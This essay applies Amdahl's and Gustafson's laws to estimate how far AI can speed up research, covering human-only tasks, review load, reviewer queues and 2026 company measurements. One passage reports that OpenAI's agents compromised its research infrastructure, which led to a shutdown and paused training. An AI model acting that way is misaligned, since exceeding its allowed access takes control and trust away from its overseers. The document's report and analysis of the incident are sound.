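# Amdahl's-law limits on research speedup from tasks only humans can do

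## Amdahl's law applied to research

Amdahl's law is a formula for how much faster a whole job runs when only part of it speeds up. It comes from computer engineering, where it describes how little a machine gains from extra processors when some steps have to run one after another. The job always takes at least as long as the steps that do not speed up, which limits the overall gain however fast the other steps become.

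The same reasoning applies to research when AI does some of the tasks and people still have to do the rest. AI companies are already in that position. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of AI development to AI systems and works faster as a result, but that no AI system can yet design and develop its own successor alone. Until one can, people will have to do some of the work at human speed.

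### The formula and its ceiling

The human-only share, $h$, is the fraction of research work that AI cannot do or is not allowed to do, measured in working time before AI help. For example, a project might have taken a research group 100 working days before it had AI help. If AI can now do the tasks that filled 80 of those days, such as coding, running experiments and drafting, then $h$ is 20%. The other 20 days are for the human-only tasks, perhaps choosing the question or signing off the result.

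If AI completes its tasks ten times faster than people did, the task speedup, $s$, is 10. The 80 days of AI tasks shrink to 8, the 20 days of human-only tasks stay at 20, and the project takes 28 days instead of 100. The overall speedup, $S$, is how many times faster the whole research process runs, which here is 100/28, or about 3.6.

For the general case, set the original working time to 1. The human-only tasks still take $h$. The rest took $1-h$ and now takes $(1-h)/s$. The overall speedup is the old time over the new time:

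$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

As $s$ grows, the second term in the denominator goes to zero and $S$ approaches $1/h$. This is the ceiling on the overall research speedup, even with unlimited AI work, if the human-only share stays fixed.

| Human-only share $h$ | $S$ when $s = 10$ | $S$ when $s = 100$ | Ceiling $1/h$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
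| 1% | 9.2 | 50.3 | 100 |

If only humans can do half the work, speeding up the rest tenfold achieves most of the possible overall speedup, and another factor of ten adds almost nothing. If only humans can do 1% of the work, the limit hardly matters at a tenfold task speedup, and the overall speedup depends almost entirely on how fast the AI is.

Blekhman gives a pessimistic example in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*. If literature review and hypothesis generation take up 5% of a project's timeline, making them 100 times faster saves less than 5% of the total. In the formula, the untouched share is 95% and $S$ is about 1.05. Blekhman counts all the waiting in a project as untouched time, including the months or years that peer review can take, so his 95% is not a human-only share in the sense above. The overall speedup is the same whatever fills the slow part, but what could be done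 to shorten that part depends a good deal on what fills it.

The calculation also assumes that people and AI take turns. If they overlapped perfectly, AI would finish its 8 days of work during the people's 20, so the project would take 20 days and already reach the ceiling of 5. The formula may therefore give a speedup that is somewhat too low for a well-organised group, but the ceiling still holds because people have the same 20 days of work to do.

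### What faster AI adds

With AI, the 100-day project takes 28 days, and human work accounts for 20 of them, or 71%. Doubling the task speedup from 10 to 20 cuts AI's work from 8 days to 4, so the project takes 24 days. $S$ rises from about 3.6 to about 4.2, which makes the research 17% faster.

The general rule is that the gain from faster AI is proportional to AI's share of the remaining time. For a small improvement in $s$:

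$$\frac{\Delta S}{S} \approx \frac{(1-h)/s}{h + (1-h)/s} \times \frac{\Delta s}{s}$$

The first fraction on the right is AI's share of the time the project still takes. At $s = 10$ that share is 8 days out of 28, or 29%, so making AI 1% faster speeds up the project by about 0.29%. At $s = 20$ the share has fallen to 17%, because each improvement leaves less AI time for the next one to cut.

Shortening the human work can help more than speeding up the AI further. If better tools let people finish their 20 days of work in 10, the project takes 18 days with AI still at tenfold speed, and $S$ is about 5.6. If the human work still took 20 days, $S$ could not exceed 5 even with infinitely fast AI.

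Real projects have more than two kinds of task, so their new duration is the sum of the time for each kind divided by its own speedup. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) applies this calculation to a hypothetical 36-month project, about the length of a PhD. The project has 24 months of cognitive work and 12 months of laboratory work, including 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten, such as time for cells to grow. If future AI speeds up the cognitive work 100-fold but leaves the laboratory work unchanged, the project takes 12.2 months, a speedup of about three times. If the other 9 months of laboratory work are also sped up 25-fold, the project takes 3.6 months, a speedup of ten times. The 3 fixed months then take up 83% of the project, up from 8.3% originally.

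The factors of 100 and 25 are the weak part of that example. Hebenstreit and colleagues took them from the upper range of published results on particular tasks, and seven of the eight senior biomedical researchers they consulted thought the factors too high for carrying out experiments. The fixed part is also biological time rather than human work, so an AI that could do everything people do would still be limited by it.

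### Why people's current share of the time is not the human-only share

In the 100-day project, the human-only share $h$ is 20% of the old working time, but after AI arrives, people account for 71% of the new working time on the group's timesheets. This second share, $q$, is larger than $h$ by a factor of the overall speedup $S$, so $q = hS$. As AI gets faster, $q$ climbs towards 100% even though people still do the same tasks.

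This confusion leads to the wrong ceiling. Someone who used 71% for $h$ would calculate a ceiling of $1/0.71$, or 1.4, for a project that already runs 3.6 times faster than it used to. The 1.4 is the further speedup that faster AI can still bring, and multiplying it by 3.6 gives the true ceiling of 5.

Counting tasks instead of hours can also misstate the human-only share. If a project has nine one-hour tasks and one eleven-hour task, AI that does the nine short ones does 90% of the tasks, but the human-only share of the hours is still 55%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, avoids this error in his economic model of AI research by weighting each task by the labour it needs, so a task of $T$ hours counts as $T$ units.

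Few groups recorded how long each task took before AI, so $h$ is hard to observe directly. It is possible to work backwards from measured speedups. Start from Amdahl's formula upside down, $1/S = h + (1-h)/s$, collect the terms in $h$, and solve:

$$h = \frac{1/S - 1/s}{1 - 1/s}$$

Alan Karp and Horace Flatt introduced this inversion for parallel computers in their 1990 paper *Measuring parallel processor performance*. Engineers call it the Karp–Flatt metric. For the 100-day project, it gives the correct value, $(0.28 - 0.1)/0.9 = 0.2$.

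Suppose a group knows only its results. It finishes projects twice as fast as before ($S = 2$), and the tasks it gives to AI go ten times faster ($s = 10$). Then $h$ is $(0.5 - 0.1)/0.9$, or 44%, and the ceiling is 2.25. If those tasks actually go only four times faster, $h$ is 33% and the ceiling is 3. If they go 100 times faster, $h$ is 49%. The estimate of $h$ can never exceed $1/S$, and errors in $s$ have a fairly small effect on it when $s$ is large. When $s$ is not much bigger than $S$, a small error in either one changes the estimate a lot.

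An $h$ recovered this way also includes every other delay. According to lecture notes from Colorado State University (2019), Amdahl's formula overestimates speedup because it leaves out overhead, the extra work of coordinating the processors, whereas Karp and Flatt's figure includes overhead because it comes from measured times. If the 100-day group also spends 10 days checking what the AI produced, the project takes 38 days, $S$ drops to 2.6, and the inversion gives 31%, although the true human-only share is 20%. Engineers use this effect to diagnose machines. According to slides from HPI, a German computer science institute, a machine has an overhead problem if the recovered fraction grows with the number of processors. A research group whose recovered $h$ kept rising as its AI got faster would have reason to suspect an overhead problem too.

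### Amdahl's argument and Gustafson's objection

Amdahl's law takes its name from *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities* (Amdahl, 1967). In it Amdahl, then at IBM, argued against the popular view that the future of computing lay in connecting many processors. For about ten years, "housekeeping" (the work of managing data) had made up a nearly constant 40% of the instructions that production programs executed, and it seemed to have to run in sequence. Amdahl thought that a special-purpose system might cut this by a factor of two, but that a factor of three was highly improbable. Housekeeping alone would limit the speedup to five to seven times. The paper contains no equations, but the modern formula gives nearly the same numbers. Half of 40% is 20%, which sets a ceiling of 5, and a third of it is 13%, which sets a ceiling of 7.5.

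Amdahl concluded that effort spent on parallel speed is wasted unless sequential speed improves by nearly as much. Applied to research, this would suggest putting less effort into making AI faster at what it already does and more into reducing the hours of work that still require people.

Two decades later, John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories published timings that seemed to break the law. *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (Gustafson, 1988) reported on three physics and engineering programs with serial fractions of 0.4 to 0.8%. For those fractions, Amdahl's formula gives a speedup of roughly 110 to 200 on 1,024 processors, but Gustafson's group measured speedups of 1,016 to 1,021.

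His explanation was that hardly anyone runs the same problem on a bigger machine. People who get more capacity enlarge the problem. They choose a finer grid or more time steps, and stop when the run takes about as long as they are willing to wait. In the Sandia programs the parallel part grew almost exactly in step with the number of processors, while loading the program and reading data in and out did not grow. Gustafson therefore held the running time constant and asked how long a single processor would need for the enlarged job. In the research terms above, with $q$ for people's share of the time after AI arrives, his formula is:

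$$\text{scaled speedup} = q + (1-q)\,s$$

This has no ceiling. It rises in a straight line with $s$ for as long as $q$ stays put.

The two formulas are consistent with each other. For the 100-day project at tenfold task speed, $q$ is 71% and Gustafson's version gives $0.71 + 0.29 \times 10$, or 3.6, the same as Amdahl's. They give different results only when AI improves further, because Amdahl's holds the amount of work fixed and Gustafson's holds the time fixed. When $s$ goes from 10 to 20, a group that wants the same result sooner finishes in 24 days instead of 28, a speedup of 4.2. A group that keeps to its 28 days can use AI's 8 days for tasks that would have taken 160 working days without AI. With the people's 20 days, that makes 180 days of work in 28, a scaled speedup of 6.4.

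Amdahl's law fits research when the goal is a particular result as early as possible. Gustafson's law fits a laboratory that has a fixed number of weeks and would use any speedup to run more experiments. But Gustafson's law measures the amount of work done, and 180 days of work is not necessarily worth 1.8 times as much as 100. A group that runs ten times as many variations on an experiment may learn only a little more, or nothing. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies both laws to people working with AI agents and takes a similar view, that expanding the workload as Gustafson describes lets people solve more routine problems in the same time but doesn't speed up exploration of new ones.

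Gustafson's way around Amdahl's limit also requires that the serial part not grow with the problem, and research may well fail this condition. Loading a program takes about as long for a fine grid as for a coarse one, but when a research project adds experiments, somebody has to read the extra results. In Liang's model, people specify what they want, check the output and correct the errors, and the effort for each grows in proportion to the size of the task. Doubling the project then doubles the human effort, so enlarging it does not raise the ceiling on speedup. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality is an assumption and calls the step "essentially bookkeeping". Gustafson had timings to support his claim about physics programs, but Liang's claim about human effort needs evidence from outside the model.

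### What the formula takes for granted

Liang also describes Amdahl's law as ultimately just algebra on the definition of a serial fraction. That seems right, so no experiment could refute it, but the description of the work that goes into the formula can be wrong. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) makes this criticism about computers, where the formula assumes a fixed split between serial and parallel parts that modern machines no longer have. For research, four simplifications matter most.

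1. The task list is fixed. The project consists of the same tasks after AI arrives as before, so nobody enlarges it, drops a slow step or picks a different project that suits AI better.
2. The proportions are fixed too. Every task has to be done in its usual amount, and no quantity of AI analysis makes up for a missing human judgement. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily more of one research task makes up for less of another; zero means not at all. The limit in Tadepalli's model reduces to $1/h$ when $\sigma$ is zero and is higher when some substitution is possible.
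3. Handing work to AI creates no new work for people. In practice there is a review load, $v$: the human checking time needed per unit of work handed to AI, in the same units as $h$.
4. The human-only share is constant. Amdahl had ten years of steady figures to back this up for housekeeping. For AI it is much less safe, since $h$ falls whenever AI learns to do a task that only people could do. Tadepalli ties the fall to the time horizon, $H$, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes half the time.

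Even a correct $S$ does not forecast the pace of progress, because AI multiplies research input, the combined effective work of people and AI. If ideas get harder to find, as Tadepalli assumes, a group can put in several times the work and see much less than several times the progress. The distinction matters most for self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff or computing power. In Tadepalli's model, this requires $h$ to shrink fast enough and efficiency, the research work done per unit of computing power on tasks AI can already do, to grow fast enough.

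## Which research tasks remain with people, and how much of the work they are

Estimating the ceiling $1/h$ requires listing the tasks that only people do and adding up the time those tasks took before AI. For AI research in late 2026, the list is fairly clear. People choose the directions, turn them into tasks, judge the results and decide what to do next, while AI writes most of the code and looks after many of the experiments. The human tasks' share of the work is much less clear. Companies publish figures that look like $h$ but measure something else.

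### The stages of an AI research project

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, has listed more than sixty tasks involved in research at a leading AI company. The tasks fall into six categories: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Epoch rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. It compiled the list from published work and brainstorming, presents it as a first attempt, and asks readers to report missing tasks.

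OpenAI used these categories to sort the output of its coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run code over many steps. According to *Research acceleration* (2026), the agents' output grew in every category between January and August 2026, including technical help and the monitoring of runs. The largest category in January was code for research and infrastructure.

**Choosing a direction.** People at OpenAI still set the research priorities. High-level planning makes up a very small share of the text that agents produce, which is consistent with this but is weak evidence by itself. A research plan might fill two pages and the code to carry it out two thousand, so planning would be a tiny share of the text even if agents did half the planning.

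In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Under this definition, people still have to define each task well. They also have to do the work between tasks, such as noticing that one result has made the next planned experiment pointless.

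The evidence on whether designing research still requires people is mixed. gentic.news reports that Anthropic compared the next steps researchers chose during research sessions with those its best model chose. The model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time in April 2026. Agents do especially well when their results can be scored. In one safety project, they closed 97% of a performance gap using 800 hours of computing that cost about $18,000, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. But picking the next step is a much smaller decision than picking the research question, and few research questions have answers that can be scored this way.

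AI now does most of the coding. Until 2023, people at Anthropic wrote their own code. They then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 they had agents that could write whole files. By May 2026, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, was writing more than 80% of the code the company accepted into its systems.

**Running experiments.** OpenAI's agents monitor runs and diagnose faults. Several teams there used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell. OpenAI offers the office hours as an anecdote, but the drop in posts is consistent with it.

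Agents do more analysis than they did in January, but people still judge which ideas and results are worth pursuing and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

### Tasks AI cannot do and tasks it may not do

People keep some research tasks, such as choosing a research programme, because AI cannot yet do them reliably. They keep others, such as deciding to release a new model, because they want a person to be accountable for the outcome, however good AI's judgement might be. Both kinds count towards the human-only share of the work, and an hour of either lowers the maximum speedup by the same amount.

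A better model can take over a task that AI does badly today, but it can't take over a task reserved for people by rule until a company or government changes the rule. People can also reserve tasks that AI already does well. If a laboratory decided after an accident that only people could edit the code that monitors its agents, $h$ would rise immediately, even though the AI's abilities hadn't changed.

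People often keep a task both because AI can't yet do it well enough and because they want to keep control of it. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. If OpenAI needs until 2028 to build it, people choose the questions today at least partly because AI isn't good enough at choosing them. But OpenAI also says the automated researcher will work under human supervision, so it intends to keep some control even then.

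Some researchers want people to keep a share of the research itself. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025) argue that AI companies should build systems that are good at doing research with people, from the first idea to the experiment. They think self-improving AI is dangerous and may take a long time to achieve in full. A company that followed their advice would have a larger $h$ than its technology required.

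Reserved decisions may take very little working time. If three people each spend a day deciding whether to release a model that took 3,000 working days to build, their decision adds only 0.1% to $h$. But such decisions can delay research by much more than the working time they take. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. Most of that time was waiting rather than human work, so it doesn't count towards $h$, but it still delayed the models.

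A delay to one project doesn't slow the whole laboratory by as much. In August OpenAI restricted Astra, its newest model, to research systems with higher security. Over the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers seem to have used the machines for other work, but the computing figures don't measure whether that work was as valuable.

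### Arguments over whether people will keep these tasks

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, expects AI to amplify people's work more than it replaces them. He argued this in a July 2026 talk at a machine-learning conference, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). His main analogy is the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, which didn't work. They took 40 years to learn to rearrange the factory around the assembly line, with new ways of training and hiring workers. Narayanan expects people to spend decades reorganising their work around AI in the same way. He advises researchers to build the skills that complement AI, along with agency, taste and judgement.

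He also has a political reason for people to keep some of the work. He expects a stronger backlash against AI than the present one if AI researchers simply accept that AI will do much of their work and set no clear boundaries. He is therefore arguing for some "may not" tasks, regardless of how many "cannot" tasks remain.

The analogy fits the wider economy better than it fits an AI laboratory. Narayanan expects whole industries to take decades to reorganise, but AI companies are about the fastest adopters of new technology. He also makes an exception for a future break with the past, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. That break would start in AI research, so his framework is least reliable there. He takes self-improvement seriously, but argues that no single milestone inside a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out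 of work.

*When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that existing evidence, including benchmark tests, is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. Most of that evidence comes from what companies choose to release, and CSET calls those releases patchy. It may therefore be difficult to detect an extreme "intelligence explosion" in advance, or to rule one out. This uncertainty is a reason not to assume that the tasks now left to people will stay with them.

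People could also keep the judgement but little of the work. The news site The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which people still set the direction, but a company of 100 does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. For 100 people to do the work of 10,000, the tasks left to them must have taken no more than 1% of the original working time. For 100,000, the limit is 0.1%. Anthropic believes it is on this path, although its people already struggle to review all the code that AI writes. So even if Narayanan is right that taste and judgement stay human, the ceiling on speedup could still be 2 or 1,000.

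### How often people step in

OpenAI has published figures that bear on how much of the work is left to people, comparing the running time of its agents with the working time of staff in its research organisation. Before June 2026, the agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work.

The human-only share of research depends on how long each task took people before AI. Running time doesn't measure that, so it doesn't show that people do one part in 4.1, or 24%, of the research. An agent might spend eight hours on a task a person could do in one, or the other way round. Several agents might also try the same task and all but one fail.

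The other figure measures how often people intervene. For tasks that researchers had given to agents, OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each would have taken a person and check whether the agent succeeded. Success rates generally rose across several levels of difficulty from January to July 2026. But people still intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

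This shows that people were often still needed on tasks that OpenAI counts as successes, but not how much time they spent. If a task would have taken a person six hours and the researcher spends five minutes correcting the agent, the correction takes 1.4% of the original time, so the task can be done at most 72 times faster. If the correction takes an hour, that is 17% of the original time, and the task can be done at most six times faster. OpenAI counts both cases as one or more interventions.

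The tasks in this sample are also not typical of research as a whole. Researchers chose them as worth handing to an agent, and OpenAI left out those whose outcome was uncertain. The sample therefore omits the work researchers kept for themselves. If that work were 30% of the total, $h$ would still be 30% even if no task in the sample needed intervention.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested more of the research process in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, giving agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are far too few to estimate a rate, and researchers may be harsh judges of other attempts at their own paper. Still, the rejections are what one would expect if AI could do most of the tasks in the middle of a project but people were needed to make the whole project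 worth publishing. They don't show how many hours of human work would have fixed the agents' papers, which is needed to estimate $h$.

### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, includes a prototype index of how much AI does in the company's own research and development. The index comes closer to a full inventory of tasks, covering 378 categories weighted by staff time.

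It uses a scale that Epoch developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main levels:

- At AL0, AI has no part in the work.
- At AL3, AI collaborates with people and can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- At AL5, AI would find a problem, work out what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and deploy it with no human involvement.

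Claude led less than 1% of the work in February 2026 and 26% in August. By August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. The increase suggests that people at Anthropic now give Claude whole tasks instead of directing it closely.

The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which worked from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is risky and that there is no standard method. An index built from such records could also easily miss some of the work that is hardest to automate, because agents log everything they do, while a researcher who spends the afternoon thinking, or talks a colleague out of a bad idea in person, may leave no record.

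### Why 74% is not the human-only share

If Claude leads 26% of the work, the other 74% is not necessarily work that only people can do, so $h$ in Amdahl's formula may be lower than 0.74. Setting $h$ to 0.74 would give a ceiling of $1/0.74$, or 1.35, which means even infinitely fast AI could make Anthropic's research only 35% faster.

That would treat all the work below AL4, which is 74% of the total, as if AI did none of it. But more than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, so at least 64 of those 74 percentage points are at AL3, where AI can do large portions of the task. It would also err in the other direction, because a task at AL4 can still contain some human-only work, such as one decision that a person might have to make in a task Claude otherwise completes.

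The calculation needs the human-only part *within* each category of task:

$$h = \sum_i w_i h_i$$

Here $w_i$ is category $i$'s share of the working time before AI, and $h_i$ is the fraction of that category's work that AI cannot do or is not allowed to do. The automation level indicates $h_i$ only roughly. To see how much the value of $h_i$ matters, suppose that 26% of the work is at AL4, 65% at AL3 and 9% below that, which is consistent with Anthropic's figures. The human-only parts in the table are made up.

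| Human-only part at AL4 | At AL3 | Below AL3 | Resulting $h$ | Ceiling $1/h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 60% | 16% | 6.1 |
| 10% | 40% | 90% | 37% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 70% | 100% | 60% | 1.7 |

All three rows are consistent with the published index, and their speedup ceilings range from below 2 to above 6. Most of the difference comes from AL3, because most of the work is at that level and "large portions" could mean almost anything from a third to nine-tenths.

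The rise from under 1% to 26% is also hard to translate into a change in $h$. In the middle row, if the 25 percentage points of work that Claude has newly come to lead were all at AL3 in February, the human-only part of that work would have fallen from 40% to 10%, which takes 7.5 points off $h$. $h$ would then have fallen from about 44% to 37%, and the ceiling would have risen from 2.3 to 2.7. That gain is useful, but much smaller than the 26-fold increase in the share of work Claude leads.

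Supervision at AL4 belongs in the review load $v$, not in $h$, because nobody had to check Claude's work before Claude existed. The same goes for monitoring agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Automated systems did nearly all the monitoring and passed about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week to people.

### What a sound estimate of the human-only share would need

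A sound estimate would start from a complete list of tasks. Epoch's list and Anthropic's 378 categories are a good basis for one if they also capture the work between tasks. The list would also record why people still do each task. If half of $h$ consists of decisions reserved for people, a forecast that extrapolates from AI's abilities will get that half wrong.

Each task then needs a weight based on how long it took before AI. Staff time today is the wrong weight for the same reason that people's current share of the time, $q$, is not $h$. If Anthropic's weights come from recent staff time, they give too much weight to the tasks that AI has helped with least. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track how researchers divide their time, among other measures, which would show where people's hours go now. To recover the old weights, a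 company would also have to look up records from before it used agents, or time skilled people doing a sample of tasks without AI.

People outside the company should check the ratings, and staff opinion is a poor substitute. The case in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026), the research organisation that measures AI time horizons, reviewed that case in May and thought the survey provided little evidence. It criticised the number of people asked, the level of detail in the questions and the way Anthropic had framed them. In earlier research, METR had also found it difficult to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

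For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR extensive access, and METR could publish its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. According to the blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR saw no bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further. That counts against a large, fixed share of work that only humans can do, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell which human tasks METR considered or how long they took.

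Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several independent organisations, who would monitor measures such as its automation index. If they rated a random sample of tasks themselves, they could measure how often they agree with Claude's ratings. They could also record how many human hours each AL3 task still takes, which would narrow the range in the table more than updating the 26% figure again.

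## When checking AI output becomes the bottleneck

Handing a task to AI creates new work for people, who have to make sure it has understood the task, read and test its output, and decide whether to accept it. In July, Anna Pertl, a doctoral student at the Whitehead Institute in Massachusetts, asked Google's Co-Scientist, an AI system that generates scientific hypotheses, how to attack a protein that runs out of control in most cancers. Overnight it read more than 700 papers, came up with 108 strategies and discarded all but one. But according to Infobae's *La IA ya propone las ideas de los científicos* (2026), Pertl and a colleague first spent almost an hour correcting how it had understood the question, because it had mistaken the protein clusters they wanted to attack for the drug. Only people who knew a lot about cancer biology could have spotted the mistake.

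### Adding the review load to the formula

If AI takes over tasks that used to fill 90 days and people need 9 days to check the results, the review load, $v$, is 10%. With checking included, Amdahl's formula becomes:

$$S = \frac{1}{h + (1-h)\left(v + \frac{1}{s}\right)}$$

As AI gets faster, $1/s$ goes to zero but $v$ stays, so the ceiling is:

$$\frac{1}{h + v(1-h)}$$

In a 100-day project with $h$ at 10%, people spend 10 days on their own tasks and 9 days checking AI output. The project therefore needs at least 19 days of human work, which lowers the maximum speedup from 10 times to about 5.3 times.

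| Review load $v$ | Ceiling at $h$ = 20% | At $h$ = 10% | At $h$ = 1% | At $h$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 5% | 4.2 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 10% | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |

Checking lowers the speedup ceiling most when AI can do nearly everything. If only humans can do $h$ = 1% of the work, a review load of $v$ = 10% cuts the ceiling from 100 to 9.2. Even if AI learned every remaining task, the ceiling would only be $1/v$, or 10. A 10% review load has the same effect as capping AI at ten times human speed.

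Enlarging the project doesn't help much either. Suppose people have 28 days, and their own tasks take 20. In the other 8 days they can check AI work that would once have taken 80 days. If faster AI produces more than that, nobody has time to check the rest.

The review load also depends on how often the AI succeeds. If a fraction $a$ of attempts are usable, people check $1/a$ attempts on average for each one they keep. If each check takes a fraction $c$ of the time a person would need to do the task, then $v = c/a$. With $c$ at 5% and half the attempts usable, $v$ is 10%.

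When few of an AI's answers are useful, checking them can take up most of the time it saves. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran its mathematics system Aletheia on 700 open problems. The Decoder's *Deepmind's research AI occasionally solves what humans can't* reports that of 200 answers that experts could clearly grade, 68.5% were wrong and only 6.5% were useful. People would therefore have to check about 15 answers to find a useful one. If each check took 5% as much work as the original task, finding that answer would take 77% as much. Mathematicians had failed to solve these problems, so success rates on everyday research tasks should be much higher.

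### Why results wait

The formula adds up working time but leaves out the time that results spend waiting for a reviewer. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, results that arrive at random, and reviews that vary randomly in length. If the reviewer can judge $\mu$ results a day and $\lambda$ arrive, each result spends on average this many days waiting and under review:

$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

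If a reviewer can judge 10 results a day and 8 arrive each day, a result takes half a day on average from arrival to finished review. At 9.5 arrivals a day it takes two days, and at 9.9 it takes ten. The reviewer still has some free time at 9.5, but it comes on days when few results arrive and can't be saved for busy days. At 10 or more arrivals a day, the backlog grows without limit.

A little extra capacity can therefore greatly shorten delays for a busy reviewer. At 9.5 arrivals a day, someone who speeds up from 10 reviews a day to 11 cuts the average delay from two days to two-thirds of a day. Real delays may be longer than in the model if results arrive in batches. For example, if agents work overnight and deliver all their results in the morning, the results wait longer than if they arrived throughout the day.

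No organisation lets a backlog grow forever. It can find more reviewers, slow down the AI or check less.

### A company that doubled its code output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company that mostly chose to check less. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that each engineer merged into the product per month. The paper analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

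In April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 pull requests, 2.09 times the monthly average in early 2025. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
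| an AI review | 19% | 84% |

Reviewers kept up by approving more changes without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Pull request volume rose to 3.1 times its original level, while the share receiving human comments fell from 39% to 21%. The number of commented reviews therefore rose to about 1.7 times its original level, so the total amount of careful human review increased. But if reviewers had kept commenting on 39% of pull requests, the same effort would have covered only 1.7 times the original volume.

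Changes that still got a careful human review also took longer. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The threshold for all merged pull requests recovered sooner, because more of them skipped careful review.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, which He and colleagues regard as roughly stable, and the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality, though, because the company had made approval easier. Counting undone changes also misses bugs that nobody has noticed and code that will be hard to maintain. Once developers were using AI heavily, their bug-fix pull requests had grown 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.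 The data don't show whether those bugs were old or came from the new AI code.

Perhaps much of the earlier review was unnecessary and the company has lowered $v$ with little harm, or perhaps the harm will show up later. Merge and reversal rates can't show which is true, and He et al. claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

He and colleagues are also cautious about how much of the doubling AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how heavily. Comparing each developer with coworkers in the same month lowers the estimated gain to about 1.5 times. They treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry, because this company put no limit on spending on AI tools and had many new code repositories, where the gains were largest. They also stress that pull requests are only a proxy for productivity.

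### Scientists have more ideas than they can test

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, looked for similar effects in research. The 637 scientists surveyed said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they put back into research. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, as Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

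Of the scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. This gives a rough bound on $v$. AI can't save more time than the tasks originally took, so a scientist who spends exactly a quarter of the saved time on checking has a review load of at most 25%. The load would be much lower if the tasks originally took far longer than the time saved.

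These are scientists' own estimates, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. The study also didn't assess the hypotheses, though Codreanu told Gamble (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026) that he suspects many are worth considering. A longer list of ideas doesn't by itself slow research. A laboratory that can run 20 experiments a year may do better choosing from 200 ideas than from 30, provided someone can pick out the good ones.

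A shortage of people to judge ideas belongs in $v$, but a shortage of laboratories to test them in does not. The two are easy to confuse because, as Gamble points out, checking an AI's prediction in a physical science often means running the experiment.

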